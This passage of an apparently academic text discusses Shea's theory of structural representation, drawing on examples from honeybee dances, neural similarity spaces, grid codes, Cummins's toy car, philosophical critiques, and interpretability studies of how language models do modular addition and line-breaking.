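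Recruits may also expect to see certain landscape features on the way. Wang, Mach and colleagues (2025), in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures*, trained dancers to fly north along a gravel road. They then released recruits at the hive, beside a similar road, or at the edge of open grassland only 185 metres from that second road. All 21 bees released at the hive began with a straight flight that matched the dance, as did 19 of 24 at the second road and 12 of 21 at the grassland. The difference between the last two groups was not statistically significant, but their searches differed more clearly. Bees released at the second road searched along it, in flights about as straight as those from the hive, while the grassland bees mostly wandered near the release site.

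Recruits from a hive 4.4 kilometres away, released at the same roadside spot, did not follow the road, so bees do not seem simply to like roads. Another control is less clear. Recruits whose dancers had flown over grassland also searched partly along the road when released at that spot, though their dancers' feeder stood beside the road.

Followers also combine dances with places they remember. In *Navigation outside of the box*, bees that knew one feeder from experience and another only from a dance sometimes took shortcuts between the two. *Honey bees use social information in waggle dances more fully when foraging* (2012) reports that foragers who had followed a dance for an unfamiliar source more often went back to a familiar one, especially a nearby one.

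These results change the description of what followers do, but they don't make the dance a structural representation. In a short cut, the useful relation is between two places in the bee's memory, one of which she learned about from a dance. If her brain uses that relation to set a course, her memory may meet Shea's conditions, as a rat's place cells may. Shea allows for places an animal has never visited. He imagines adding a place cell that doesn't respond to any location but is linked to the other cells, and says it would represent a place because of those links. A danced location could enter a bee's inner map in a similar way, with the dance supplying only the new point and the map supplying its relations to everything else.

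Other dances also influence a bee, but she doesn't need to use the relations between them for this to happen. UC San Diego's *Complex learned social behavior discovered in bees waggle dance* describes young bees that had no chance to follow a dancer before they first danced. Their dances were more disordered and encoded distance incorrectly, so earlier dances apparently help a bee learn the code. Followers also usually attend several runs of a dance before they leave, and may average them. But all those runs indicate the same place, so the differences between them are noise, which averaging would remove rather than use to represent a distance between places.

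A bee that followed dances for two patches and then flew straight from one patch to the other would come closest to using two dances together. Even this bee could not rely on the angle between the dances alone, because the dance for a given place changes as the sun moves. The morning and midday dances for the 384-metre feeder, for example, differ by 60°. She would first have to turn each dance into a location, and the relation between the remembered locations, rather than between the dances, would then guide her flight.

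## Judging how alike two birds look

Someone deciding whether a heron looks more like a stork or a robin has to compare the birds, whereas a bee can act on one dance and ignore all the others. The brain might compare the birds by comparing the patterns of activity each bird produces in it.

### Distances between patterns of activity

Brains have activation spaces too, with the firing rate of each neuron as one axis. Suppose two neurons respond to three birds at these rates, in spikes per second (the numbers are invented):

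- robin: 10 and 20
- sparrow: 13 and 24
- heron: 40 and 60

By Pythagoras, the robin and sparrow patterns are √(3² + 4²) = 5 apart. The sparrow and heron patterns are √(27² + 36²) = 45 apart, and the robin and heron patterns are 50 apart.

Shea calls Paul Churchland the leading philosophical proponent of the idea that such distances matter to how representations work. For Churchland, roughly, what a pattern represents depends on where it lies relative to the others. But if only distances mattered, any three things that differed by the right amounts would fit equally well, which is the weakness Newman found in Russell's theory. Shea avoids this by letting each pattern also correlate with a kind of object, as each place cell correlates with a place.

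*Representational similarity analysis* compares a space of this kind with another set of differences. Researchers show someone a set of pictures, record a pattern of activity for each one, and calculate how much the patterns differ for every pair. They then correlate these differences, usually by rank, with a second measure of difference for the same pairs, which might come from the pictures themselves, people's ratings or another brain. If people rated the differences between the three pairs of birds as 1, 7 and 8, the two rankings would agree perfectly. Because the method compares only distances, researchers don't have to match neurons in one brain to neurons in another. They can also use it on artificial networks, including language models.

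A high correlation means that neural distance and the other measure come close to a structural correspondence. As with the pebbles and the alarm calls, this doesn't establish whether the brain uses the correspondence.

### One person's brain and that person's judgements

Charest, Kievit and colleagues (2014), in *Unique semantic space in the brain of each beholder predicts perceived similarity*, studied differences between individuals. They showed 20 people 72 pictures (2,556 pairs) of bodies, faces, places and objects, some from the person's own life. They recorded activity with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen in small blocks of tissue, so each axis of the space stood for a block rather than a single neuron.

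Each person's pattern of distances was stable across days and differed from everyone else's. In the inferior temporal cortex, a region important for recognising objects, the pattern also predicted how that person's similarity judgements differed from other people's, but only for the personally meaningful pictures. *Activity in perirhinal and entorhinal cortex predicts perceived visual similarities* reports a related result for objects within one category, where activity in two nearby regions predicted people's own judgements better than it predicted other people's.

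Everyone sees the same shapes and colours in the pictures, so those can't explain why one person's neural distances predict that person's judgements in particular. If everyone had the same neural distances and made the same judgements, both might simply reflect the pictures.

Shea concludes that people probably judge similarity using neural distance. He imagines a simple procedure in which someone looks at two pictures in turn, the brain measures how far apart the two neural patterns are, and the person calls the pictures similar if the distance is small. If the person has also received feedback for judging correctly, sorting things by similarity can become a task function, and the correspondence between neural distance and similarity directly explains success at it. That correspondence would be a UE structural correspondence, and the distance between two patterns would represent how alike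 the two objects are.

The similarity need not be in an objective property such as length. Someone choosing a colour scheme for other people gets good feedback by tracking which colours people in general find alike. Shea admits that his example is simplified, because people usually judge similarity in order to do something else.

Charest and colleagues' result supports the inference that neural distances produce judgements of similarity, but does not prove it. A man who remembers that two very different vases both belonged to his grandmother may judge them alike for that reason, and the same memory may make his brain's responses to them more alike. His neural distances would then predict his judgement without producing it.

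### A space of birds

Constantinescu, O'Reilly and Behrens (2016), in *Organizing Conceptual Knowledge in Humans with a Grid-like Code*, studied similarities that people had only just learned. Their 28 participants saw bird silhouettes that varied in neck length and leg length. We can plot each bird as a point on a graph, with neck length on the horizontal axis and leg length on the vertical axis. Some of the birds were paired with Christmas symbols, and participants had to learn the pairings.

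*Non-hexagonal neural dynamics in vowel space* describes the task in the scanner. Participants watched a bird change shape for one second, then imagined it continuing to change in the same way for four more. They then chose the symbol paired with the bird they would have reached. The ratio between the changes in the legs and the neck gave the direction of travel across the graph.

The researchers were looking for a sign of *grid cells*. In rats, each of these cells fires at many places, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. When people move through a virtual landscape, the fMRI signal in some regions rises and falls six times as the direction of movement goes through a full circle. A simple model of the signal is

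signal = a + b cos 6(θ − φ),

where θ is the direction of movement, φ is the orientation of the person's grid, and a and b are constants. If φ is 15° and b is positive, the signal peaks at 15°, 75°, 135° and so on. A bird whose neck and legs lengthen equally moves at 45°, halfway between two peaks, where the signal is lowest.

Constantinescu and colleagues found this six-fold signal while people imagined the birds changing, in regions much like those active when people navigate physical space. The signal was consistent across sessions, whether they were less than an hour or more than a week apart. The six-fold pattern suggests that the participants' brains organised the two lengths as a single two-dimensional space, since there is no reason to expect six peaks from a code for leg length alone.

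Shea says the experiment shows that neural distance corresponds to similarity in that space, but the six-fold signal depends on direction. In the formula, a slight change to a bird and a large one in the same direction give the same value. How the signal arises is still unclear, according to *Quantitative modeling of the emergence of macroscopic grid-like representations*. Distance may have a separate code, and Viganò and Piazza (2020) treat distance and direction separately in *Distance and Direction Codes Underlie Navigation of a Novel Semantic Space*. The bird experiment is therefore good evidence that people learned the space, but the study of personal pictures is more relevant to whether they judge similarity by neural distance.

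### Distances that the brain might never measure

Baker and colleagues explain that the distances between patterns are enough to predict how well a linear probe could sort the pictures into any two groups. Representational similarity analysis therefore has the same limitation as a probe and can't show that the brain uses those distances.

Suppose a person's only task is to name birds. The robin pattern triggers the word "robin" and the sparrow pattern triggers "sparrow", much as each alarm call triggers its own response in a vervet. Neural activity is noisy, so a sparrow will sometimes produce a pattern closer to the usual one for a robin, and the person will give the wrong name. The person will confuse robins with herons less often because those patterns are further apart. Neural distance would then predict the person's mistakes, even though nothing in the brain had compared the two birds.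 Similarly, Shea warns that distances can predict reaction times even if no computation uses those distances.

Yu, Vaidya and colleagues (2025), in *A parietal grid-like code rotates with cognitive maps*, found a structure that matched a task but apparently did not guide how people performed it. Participants moved coloured shields around a planet to block missiles, and each colour had its own target location. Occasionally, all the targets rotated by 90° without warning. After seeing where one target had gone, people could often work out where the others were.

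A six-fold signal in the right posterior parietal cortex rotated with the targets. Because the signal repeats every 60°, turning it by 90° has the same effect as turning it by 30°, which puts the peaks where the troughs were. The researchers found roughly this shift, but it seems to have come too slowly to explain how quickly people adjusted. Signals in other regions for the targets' identity and location followed performance more closely. The slower signal may do something else, such as help with later learning.

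In Ma and Kragel (2026), *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, eighteen people watched faces change expression or read pairs of phrases, and judged whether the emotion had become more or less pleasant, or more or less intense. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the front of the brain, had the six-fold pattern related to direction. The pattern's strength did not clearly differ between trials where people's judgements agreed with the group's ratings and trials where they disagreed, but signals related to distance in the same region predicted judgements from trial to trial.

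That makes distance the better candidate for what people used, but there is only weak evidence that the six-fold pattern played no part. The estimated difference between the two kinds of trial was 0.0049, compared with 0.0072 for the six-fold effect itself, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

An intervention would be a more direct test. Suppose experimenters could move the sparrow pattern towards the heron pattern while the person still recognised the sparrow. If the brain uses neural distance, the person should judge the two birds more alike, and moving any other two patterns closer by the same amount should have a similar effect. fMRI can't provide this test because it records the patterns without changing them.

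### How accurate the correspondence must be

Neural distances need not match similarities perfectly, just as a rat's delays need not match distances perfectly. The same silhouette seen twice will produce slightly different neural patterns, so the distance between those patterns will be small but not zero, although the silhouettes are identical. Shea requires only that the correspondence hold approximately on the occasions that explain the system's success.

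To compare candidates, he asks how far each one was from the truth on those occasions. A candidate correspondence says how different two birds should be, given the distance between their patterns. On occasion k, call this predicted difference pₖ and the actual difference dₖ. One simple measure of the total error is

E = w₁|p₁ − d₁| + w₂|p₂ − d₂| + …,

where the weight wₖ is larger for occasions that mattered more. A smaller error usually makes a correspondence a better candidate, but the smallest error doesn't automatically win, as the example of brightness on the rat's track showed.

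Shea proposes an *evidential test*. For each exploitable correspondence, we ask how much greater accuracy would raise the system's chance of performing its task functions, and how much lower accuracy would reduce it. The correspondence whose accuracy most affects success is a good candidate for the system's representational content.

Suppose people see a sample bird and choose which of two others is more like it. They get feedback based on neck and leg length together. In this invented example, the three numbers for each bird are its differences from the sample in neck length, leg length and image size. The last three columns show which bird is closer to the sample by each measure.

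| Pair | Bird A | Bird B | Neck and legs | Legs alone | Image size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 1, 3 | 4, 3, 1 | A | A | B |
| 2 | 3, 4, 1 | 0, 2, 2 | B | B | A |
| 3 | 4, 0, 3 | 0, 3, 2 | B | A | B |
| 4 | 0, 2, 1 | 3, 4, 4 | A | A | A |

In the first pair, for example, bird A is √(0² + 1²) = 1 from the sample in the two-dimensional space, and bird B is √(4² + 3²) = 5 away, so A is the right answer.

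Someone whose neural distances were pure noise would get two of the four right on average. If those distances matched the two-dimensional space perfectly, they would get all four right. A perfect match with leg length alone would give three right, and a perfect match with image size would give two, no better than guessing. The two-dimensional space therefore does best on this test. Shea finds the same ranking for the task of turning one bird into another with as little adjustment as possible, and adds that a better match with image size might make people worse at it.

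The answer depends on the feedback. If the experimenters rewarded people for judging leg length alone, A would be the right answer for the third pair. Distances that matched leg length would then give four right answers, while distances that matched the two-dimensional space would give only three.

Like the vervets' eagle call, a correspondence could also be inaccurate most of the time and still pass the test if it was accurate when success depended on it.

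Shea admits that the test may give an unclear answer or none, or be of little practical use. The candidates overlap because leg length is one of the two dimensions of the space. A change that improves the match with the whole space will often improve the match with leg length too, and experimenters would struggle to separate the effects. The test also assumes that the brain uses neural distance. The table shows which similarity the distances would represent if people chose by them, but not whether people do choose by them.

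### From similarity to experience

Some theories of consciousness also rely on matching structures. *Neurophenomenal structuralism* holds that we can characterise an experience only by its relations to other experiences, and that relations among brain states mirror these relations. For example, the experience of blue is more like that of purple than orange, so the brain states for blue and purple should be more alike than those for blue and orange. Researchers work out the structure of colour experience from people's similarity judgements, which arrange the hues in a ring even though wavelengths of light form a line. They can then search the brain for the structure that best matches the ring.

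Paßler and Doerig (2024), in *Neurophenomenal Structuralism and the Role of Computational Context*, argue that the brain structure that best matches the structure of experience may be the wrong one. Researchers can measure the structure of experience only through reports and other behaviour. If the brain structure that mirrors experience did not shape those reports in a way that preserved its relations, the reports would be no guide to it. Paßler and Doerig therefore propose that theories matching brain structure to experience should count only structures that later processing can exploit, an idea they take partly from Shea. They think this excludes the anatomical layout of neurons. Distances between patterns of activity can qualify only if later stages of processing use them, and what the dimensions of this activity space stand for depends on how those stages use them.

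This is a sensible rule for deciding which theories experiments can support. It is less convincing as a claim about what experience is, because a brain structure might accompany an experience without affecting any report. It is hard to see how anyone could find out whether this happens. Shea's claim about the birds doesn't depend on it, because he holds that distances between patterns can represent similarities between objects whether or not the person experiences those similarities.

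## A toy car steered by a slotted card

It is hard to find out whether a brain measures the distances between its own patterns of activity, but every working part is in plain view in a toy car that the philosopher Robert Cummins described in 1996. The car has no driver and nothing that detects the road. A pin sits in a slot that runs the length of a card. As the car rolls forward, cog wheels on the rear axle pull the card through the car, so the pin travels along the slot. The pin turns the front wheels right where the slot lies to the right of the card's centre line, and left where it lies to the left. The car gets to the end of a walled track without hitting the sides if the track's turns match the card.

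### One step of the car's operation

Suppose that the track is 10 metres long and the card 20 cm, so that each centimetre of card goes with 50 cm of track. (The measurements are invented.)

| Stretch of track | Stretch of card | Slot | Front wheels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 m | 0 to 4 cm | in the centre | straight |
| 2 to 3 m | 4 to 6 cm | 3 mm to the right | turned right |
| 3 to 7 m | 6 to 14 cm | in the centre | straight |
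| 7 to 8 m | 14 to 16 cm | 3 mm to the left | turned left |
| 8 to 10 m | 16 to 20 cm | in the centre | straight |

When the car has rolled 1.5 metres, the pin is 3 cm along the card. As the car rolls another 50 cm, the cogs pull the card on by 1 cm, which brings the pin to 4 cm. The slot shifts to the right there, so the front wheels turn right. The car is now 2 metres along the track, where the bend begins.

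Shea takes the representational vehicles to be the successive positions of the pin, although the card looks like a map that is there all the time. The pin's distance along the card represents the car's location, and its sideways displacement is an instruction about how to steer there. The distance between two pin positions corresponds to the distance between two places on the track. The car also relies on the pin's starting position correlating with the car's starting place, and on the turning of the cogs correlating with the distance the car moves.

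The pin's position and the slot's shape can be wrong independently. If someone puts the car down at the 1-metre mark with the pin at zero, it will turn a metre too late, because the pin misrepresents where the car is. If the car starts in the right place but the slot shifts at 5 cm instead of 4, it will turn half a metre too late, because the slot represents the bend as farther from the start than it is.

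### A goal from the designer

Nothing so far makes reaching the end of the track a task function of the car, so Shea adds two things to Cummins's description. The first is a mechanism that sets the pin to match wherever someone puts the car down. The car can then reach the end from many starting points, which makes the outcome robust. Shea also supposes that someone designed the car to get there, since design can stand in for selection or learning.

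Because the car's goal comes from a designer, we can't use the car to explain how content arises where there was none before. But the designer only has to supply the goal. A builder might find the card in a drawer and keep it because the car stopped crashing, without knowing why. On Shea's definitions, the pin positions would still have the same contents, because those contents depend on how the car gets to the end, not on what the builder thinks of the card.

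### A car that always senses its position

Now suppose the track has a number painted on every 50 cm stretch, and a sensor under the car reads each number and moves the pin to the matching part of the card. The pin's position correlates with the car's location more reliably than before, and the card still matches the track. Yet Shea says a car that constantly detected its location this way would not be exploiting the structural correspondence.

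We can see why by cutting the card into 20 strips, each 1 cm long, and shuffling them. The sensing car would run as well as ever with the strips in any order, as long as each number sent the pin to the right strip. Cummins's car would crash, because rolling 50 cm takes its pin to whichever strip comes next. The sensing car follows 20 separate instructions, much like the bees that followed a jumbled list of flights.

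An intermediate car might read a number only every 2 metres and depend on the card's distances the rest of the time. It would be more reliable than Cummins's car, in which errors build up. If the cogs undercounted by 2 per cent, the pin would be 20 cm of track behind by the end. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, expect real systems to be mixed in this way, because an uncorrected inner model could drift disastrously far from the world.

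### Ramsey's job description

William Ramsey used a car like this one in his 2007 book *Representation Reconsidered*, which is about what job a state must do to count as a representation. Morgan (2013), in *Representations gone mental*, illustrates the question with a physiologist who says that kidneys use representations to filter blood. We could accept the physiologist's account of the kidney's parts and hormones and still ask why any of it counts as representing. Ramsey asks the same of cognitive science, and calls this the *job description challenge*. To meet it, a theory must explain, without relying on an inner interpreter, how a state can be about something, how it can be wrong, and how its content bears on what it does.

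Ramsey thinks the car meets the challenge, because its groove stands in for the road and the car obviously has no mind that interprets the groove. He thinks detectors, which he calls *receptors*, fail it. Someone who plants a tree to give shade at a certain time of day relies on a dependable link between the shadow and the sun, but the shadow is there to keep people cool, not to inform them of the sun's position. An infrared sensor in an automatic tap likewise just turns on the water, as a handle would. If Ramsey is right, the car and the frog's fly detector differ in kind, and many of the states that neuroscientists call representations are not representations.

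### Whether the match causes success

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski agree that the two differ in kind, and first ask what a structural match contributes. They use James Woodward's account of causation, on which X causes Y if, in suitable circumstances, an intervention on X alone would change Y. Here X is the degree of similarity between a vehicle and its target, and Y is how well the system performs. Similarity causes success if increasing it improves performance and reducing it worsens performance. They expect this to hold only up to a point, since a map that showed everything would be too complicated to use.

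We can change the similarity between the card and the track only by changing one of them, so a critic might say that the card's shape is the real cause. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski answer objections of this kind by distinguishing what a system does from whether it succeeds. Suppose there is another track, B, which bends left where track A bends right, and that it has its own matching card.

| | Track A | Track B |
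|---|---|---|
| Card A | reaches the end | crashes |
| Card B | crashes | reaches the end |

Changing the card always changes how the car steers, but whether the change helps depends on the track. If we change both together, the car steers differently and succeeds just as often. We can predict success in all four cases from whether the card matches the track, but not from the card or the track alone.

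This is a good argument that correspondence can cause success, but it applies to detectors too. A frog's snaps succeed only if its cell fires when a fly is there, and we could draw the same table for two detectors and two kinds of prey.

Gładziejewski and Miłkowski separate the cases using a thermostat, whose metal strip changes shape with the temperature and switches the furnace on and off. They imagine a strip whose shape at 33 °C is closer to its shape at 17 °C than to its shape at 34 °C. The thermostat will still work if that shape sets the furnace correctly for 33 °C. The strip is like the shuffled card in the sensing car, because the relations between its shapes don't affect whether the thermostat works.

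They also point to a difference in control. Someone who knows a walk well turns left on seeing the church, while a stranger with satellite navigation turns when the device says so. The surroundings control the first person's walk, while a stored map partly controls the stranger's. This difference is less useful as a dividing line, since an egg timer is also controlled from the inside. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski accept that inner control is not enough for representation unless the system also exploits a similarity.

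### Oil lights and plant clocks

Morgan denies that receptors and structural representations differ in kind. The positions of a fuel gauge's needle mirror the levels of fuel in the tank. A car's oil light has only two states, but they mirror two conditions of the oil, so it is also a measuring instrument, just a less discriminating one. We could reduce a gauge from 100 marks to 50, then to 10 and then to 2, and it would still correspond to the fuel at every step. Morgan concludes that "Receptors just are structural representations." Artiga's *Understanding Structural Representations* places Nirshberg and Shapiro on the same side, as they hold that the difference is one of degree.

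The series of gauges shows that every detector has some structural correspondence with what it detects. Shea accepts this, as his treatment of the vervets' alarm calls shows. But a driver can act on one reading of the gauge without comparing it to any other, however many marks the gauge has. If the difference is one of degree, it is more likely to be in how much a system relies on relations between its states, as with cars that read the painted numbers more or less often.

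A critic could reply that even the scrambled strip mirrors temperature if we order its shapes by how they set the furnace. But that order comes entirely from the furnace's reactions, so it is open to Shea's objection to Gallistel's look-up tables.

Morgan's other argument is about plants. Almost all organisms have an internal clock with a period of about 24 hours, which daylight keeps in step with the Earth's rotation. *Lavatera cretica*, a kind of mallow, uses its clock to turn its leaves overnight towards where the sun will rise, and can keep doing this for several days without sunlight. *Arabidopsis*, a small relative of mustard, uses its clock to prepare chemical defences before insects attack. These clocks correspond to the cycle of day and night, guide what the plant does, and keep working without sunlight. Morgan infers that they are structural representations even on a definition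 that requires use "offline", away from the thing represented. But plants don't remember past summers or imagine future ones, so structural representation can't be what makes a representation mental.

A mallow in the dark works much like Cummins's car. The last daylight sets the clock, as someone sets the pin, and an internal process takes over. If the clock ran on a 25-hour cycle, it would be four hours late after four cycles, which would explain why the leaves were facing the wrong way at dawn. Whether the plant meets Shea's definition depends on whether any of its processes use the interval between two states of the clock, or whether each state only triggers its own response. Shea could accept either answer, because he doesn't require a system with content to have a mind. Morgan's argument is a much bigger problem for anyone who hopes to use inner models to explain what is special about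 thought.

### A smoke alarm that meets four conditions

Facchin, in *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge*, tests what he considers the most demanding definition available, from earlier work by Gładziejewski. It has four conditions:

- the vehicle is structurally similar to its target
- the system uses this similarity to guide its actions towards the target
- the vehicle can work without being in causal contact with the target
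- the system can detect the vehicle's errors.

Cartographic maps meet all four conditions, which is why Gładziejewski thought that anything meeting them functions as a representation. Facchin accepts Ramsey's view that receptors don't function as representations, but argues that some receptors meet the conditions.

Facchin's case for the similarity conditions depends on how a receptor's states change over time. Suppose the temperature of a room goes from 18 °C to 20 and then to 19. The strip in the thermostat must take the shapes for 18, 20 and 19 °C in the same order, or the furnace will be on or off at the wrong time. Facchin infers that every working receptor relies on a structural similarity between two sequences. But the sequences match only because each shape matches the temperature when it occurs, so nobody could break the match in order without breaking some of the individual matches.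 The furnace responds to the strip's present shape regardless of earlier ones, so the match in order adds nothing to the explanation of how the thermostat works.

One of his examples for the other conditions is a robot whose networks compare the sensory signals they receive with the ones they should receive. The differences drive its motors, so in a simple sense it detects errors. The robot learned to find a reward at one end of a T-shaped maze. It started each trial out of contact with the reward and turned towards the side on which it had sensed a touch.

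Facchin's smoke alarm is a simpler case. An ordinary optical alarm rings when smoke deflects a beam of light inside it. Suppose fires in a certain building also produce heavy toxic fumes, which stay near the floor after the fire is out and never reach the alarm on the ceiling. An engineer adds a capacitor, which stores charge while the alarm's circuit is closed and then releases it slowly. A longer fire leaves more fumes and more charge, so the bell keeps ringing for about as long as the fumes remain. To correct false alarms, the engineer also adds a timer that switches the bell off unless a sensor detects heat.

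The capacitor now meets all four conditions. The philosopher Jonny Lee has suggested dropping the condition about errors, in which case the capacitor would qualify even without the timer. But Facchin thinks it is obviously just a battery that keeps a bell ringing, and concludes that the conditions don't describe the job of a representation.

The capacitor is a harder case than the thermostat. Its charge falls as the fumes clear, although nothing detects the fumes, much as the car's pin moves on although nothing detects the bend. Calling the capacitor a battery doesn't show that it represents nothing, since the card in the car is just a piece of cardboard. But the car gets from one pin position to the next by using a distance that means the same anywhere on the card, while the bell responds only to whether enough charge is left. Shea could therefore deny that the alarm uses a relation between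 levels of charge. He could still say that the charge represents lingering fumes because it correlates with them, provided that the alarm's responses are varied enough to count as robust. Facchin's example counts against the four conditions only if we share his intuition that a capacitor can't represent anything.

### Artiga's five definitions

Artiga thinks the two sides have often misunderstood each other because they mean different things by "using" a correspondence. He distinguishes five definitions, each stricter than the one before, and gives a mechanism that meets each.

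| What the definition requires | A mechanism that meets it |
|---|---|
| A correspondence explains how the system uses its vehicles | A cell that switches on when a cricket hears a bat |
| The system uses the relation between vehicles too | A bee's learned link between a colour and sugar |
| Some part of the system is also sensitive to that relation | Neurons that fire in step when they respond to the same object |
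| The system also performs several mathematical operations on the vehicles | An insect's comparison of a remembered view with the present one |
| The system can also do this offline | A rat's place cells |

The cricket's cell meets only the loosest definition. Suppose it fires 50 times faster when the cricket hears ultrasound. If an injection made it fire 100 times faster instead, but still at the right moments, the cricket would escape bats as often as before. Its success therefore doesn't depend on how much faster the cell fires.

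The bee does use a relation. Artiga imagines a child who paints all the flowers in a garden pink, so that bees nearby learn to link pink with nectar. When the paint is gone, these bees do worse than bees that learned to link yellow with nectar in a field of sunflowers. The link in the bee's brain has to match a lasting connection in the world. But the bee probably has no further mechanism that responds to the strength of the link, so it fails the third definition.

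Artiga then presents a dilemma for the view that structural representations are the clearest examples of representation because they use a correspondence. The looser definitions count detectors, or pairs of linked detectors, as structural representations. The stricter ones exclude them, but the features they add, rather than the correspondence, may make the remaining cases look so clearly representational. For example, a system that can plan a route to somewhere it isn't has to deal with something absent, which already suggests representation. A system can also have some of these features without the others, so the strictest definition may not pick out a natural kind.

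Cummins's car supports the point that the features can occur separately. It plausibly meets the third definition, since its steering depends systematically on distances along the card, but Morgan notes that such a groove works only while the car is moving, so it can't be used offline. Artiga's dilemma is less convincing when applied to the third definition, because the shuffled card suggests that, at least in the car, sensitivity to a relation is what using the correspondence consists of, rather than something added to it. Artiga counts Shea among his opponents, but Shea doesn't need structural representations to be the clearest examples of representation, because he thinks that the frog's detector represents too. He does need correspondence to be a source of content in its own right.

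### Why correspondence is not a kind of correlation

A sceptic could accept everything about the car and still say that correlation alone explains how it steers. A relation between representational vehicles usually correlates with the relation it represents. For instance, a learned link between two place cells makes it more probable that their places are close together. Similarly, the pin's position correlates with the car's throughout the run.

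In the car, though, this correlation exists because of the correspondence. After the start, only the cogs and the card's proportions keep the pin in step with the car. Shea gives three further reasons for distinguishing the correlation from the correspondence.

Shea's example of the eyes shows that a system can use a relation between vehicles purely because it correlates with something else. Suppose a person whose eyes are 6 cm apart looks at an object 30 cm straight ahead. Each eye turns inwards by about 5.7°, so their directions differ by about 11.4°. If the object is 60 cm away, they differ by about 5.7°. Let firing rate A represent the direction of the left eye and rate B that of the right. The difference between the rates indicates how far away the object is, and the brain can use it to guide the hand. But this difference represents the distance to the object, which is not a relation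 between the two eye directions, so Shea denies that it is a structural representation.

The difference in firing rates also corresponds to the angle between the eyes, which is a relation between the things A and B represent. But this correspondence doesn't meet Shea's requirement of an unmediated explanation, because the angle helps the hand reach the object only by correlating with distance. The example still shows that using a relation is not enough for structural representation, though it doesn't show that structural representation could exist without any correlation.

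Shea also discusses a related objection, that every computation mirrors the world in its steps and so would involve structural representation. He replies that a useful step may rely on some fact without representing it. In the car, the gearing of the cogs relies on the fact that 1 cm of card corresponds to 50 cm of track. But no state of the car stands for this scale, and the car can't use it in any other calculation.

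Shea's next reason is the new place cell, whose content comes only from its links to other cells. Suppose that its delays to the cells for three known places are 30, 40 and 50 ms, at 1 ms per centimetre. On a flat floor, two of these distances usually leave two possible points, and the third rules one out. The new cell would then represent the remaining point even if it had never fired there. A sceptic can reply that the links probably came from experience and so carry correlational information about distances. Even if they do, the cell's content doesn't come from a correlation between its own firing and a place, unlike the content of the frog's detector. The argument is weaker if the links formed at random, because the three delays might then fit no point, and it is unclear what the cell would represent.

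The last reason is that a correspondence could be useful even if it carried no correlational information. In an example Shea borrows from Hilary Putnam, an ant crawling in the sand happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill. Someone who noticed the likeness could use it to compare the length of Churchill's nose with the distance between his eyes, even though Churchill had no influence on the ant.

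Something similar might happen in a brain. Groups of neurons can fall spontaneously into repeating cycles, and a cycle of ten states might match ten stages in the life of a plant. The state matching the flower might come 60 ms before the state matching the fruit, and the plant might take 60 days to get from flower to fruit. An animal that saw the flower could then use the interval in its brain to work out when to come back for the fruit.

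How much luck this requires depends on whether the animal uses only the order of the states or also the intervals between them. Any cycle of ten states matches the order of any other cycle of ten stages, so a match in order takes no luck. A match in all the intervals would be a remarkable coincidence, and Shea's example needs the intervals to match at least roughly. He claims only that such a case is possible, though he thinks it is not too far-fetched.

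The correspondence between the animals' cycles and the plant's would explain their first successful trips to the fruit, when there was not yet any correlation to exploit. The sceptic might say that the cycle would soon carry correlational information anyway, because animals whose cycles matched the plant's would eat better and leave more descendants. A certain cycle would then make it more probable that the local plants had a certain rhythm. But selection could favour those animals only after they had found the fruit.

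## A language model that counts characters to break lines

Cummins's car is easy to understand because someone designed it. Nobody designs the inner workings of a trained network, but researchers can test whether its processing depends on a relation between its internal states. This is very hard to test in a rat or a person.

### Adding on a circle

In modular arithmetic, numbers start again from zero when they reach a limit, as hours do on a clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small *transformer*, the design that language models use, to add numbers from 0 to 112 in this way, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. It trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs, and at first it only memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through these examples, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right. *Mechanistic Indicators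 of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes this as a change from rote memorisation to principled understanding, though the network's states could have content without any understanding.

When Nanda and colleagues took the trained network apart, they found that it placed each number at an angle on several circles and added the angles. A clock face has one such circle, with 30° for each hour. To find the time five hours after nine o'clock:

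- 9 is at 270° and 5 is at 150°
- 270° + 150° = 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°
- 60° is two o'clock.

The network then gives every possible answer c a score, which depends on how close c is to the point it has reached. On the clock, this would be

score(c) = cos(30° × (9 + 5 − c)).

The answer 2 gets cos 360° = 1, the highest possible score. Its neighbours 1 and 3 get 0.87, and 8, opposite 2 on the clock, gets −1.

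If the 113 numbers were spaced once around a circle, neighbours would be only 3.2° apart and would score almost the same. The network instead used five circles, which the numbers go around 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times. On the first, neighbours are 44.6° apart, so the right answer scores clearly higher than the numbers next to it. An answer that is 8 too high still scores 0.998 on that circle, but −0.99 on the second. If all five circles count equally, the right answer totals 5 and this wrong one about 1.4.

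Removing any of the five circles from the network's output made its predictions much worse, while removing everything else improved them slightly. This is strong evidence that the network uses the circles. However, adding two angles doesn't require structural representation, just as adding two firing rates doesn't. The scoring step is a better candidate for structural representation, because each score depends on the angle between two points, and the same angle has the same effect anywhere on the circle. But the points for the possible answers are fixed in the network's weights, so it is debatable whether they are vehicles.

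Not every network that can do such sums works this way. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that different training settings can produce quite different mechanisms. Larger models also use circles. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) examined how the language model Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as which month comes four months after June. The model relies on the circles it also uses for ordinary addition, which repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, and not on a circle of twelve months, even though that would seem ideal.

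### Room for one more word

Language models learn partly from text with lines of limited width, such as source code, email archives and court rulings. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a model made by the AI company Anthropic, predicts where such lines end. Anthropic first published their study, *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, in October 2025.

In one of the paper's examples, the limit is 50 characters per line. The last line so far is "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42. The next word is "aluminum", which would bring the line to 51 characters with the space before it, so a newline character should come first. If the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which would fit.

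A person can see whether a word will fit on a line, but the model receives only a number for each *token* (a word or part of a word), which doesn't give the token's length. So the model has to keep track of how many characters have come since the last newline, work out the limit from earlier lines, and compare the room left with the length of the next word. Gurnee and colleagues tested it on prose they had wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters. By the third line, it gave newlines a high probability in the right places.

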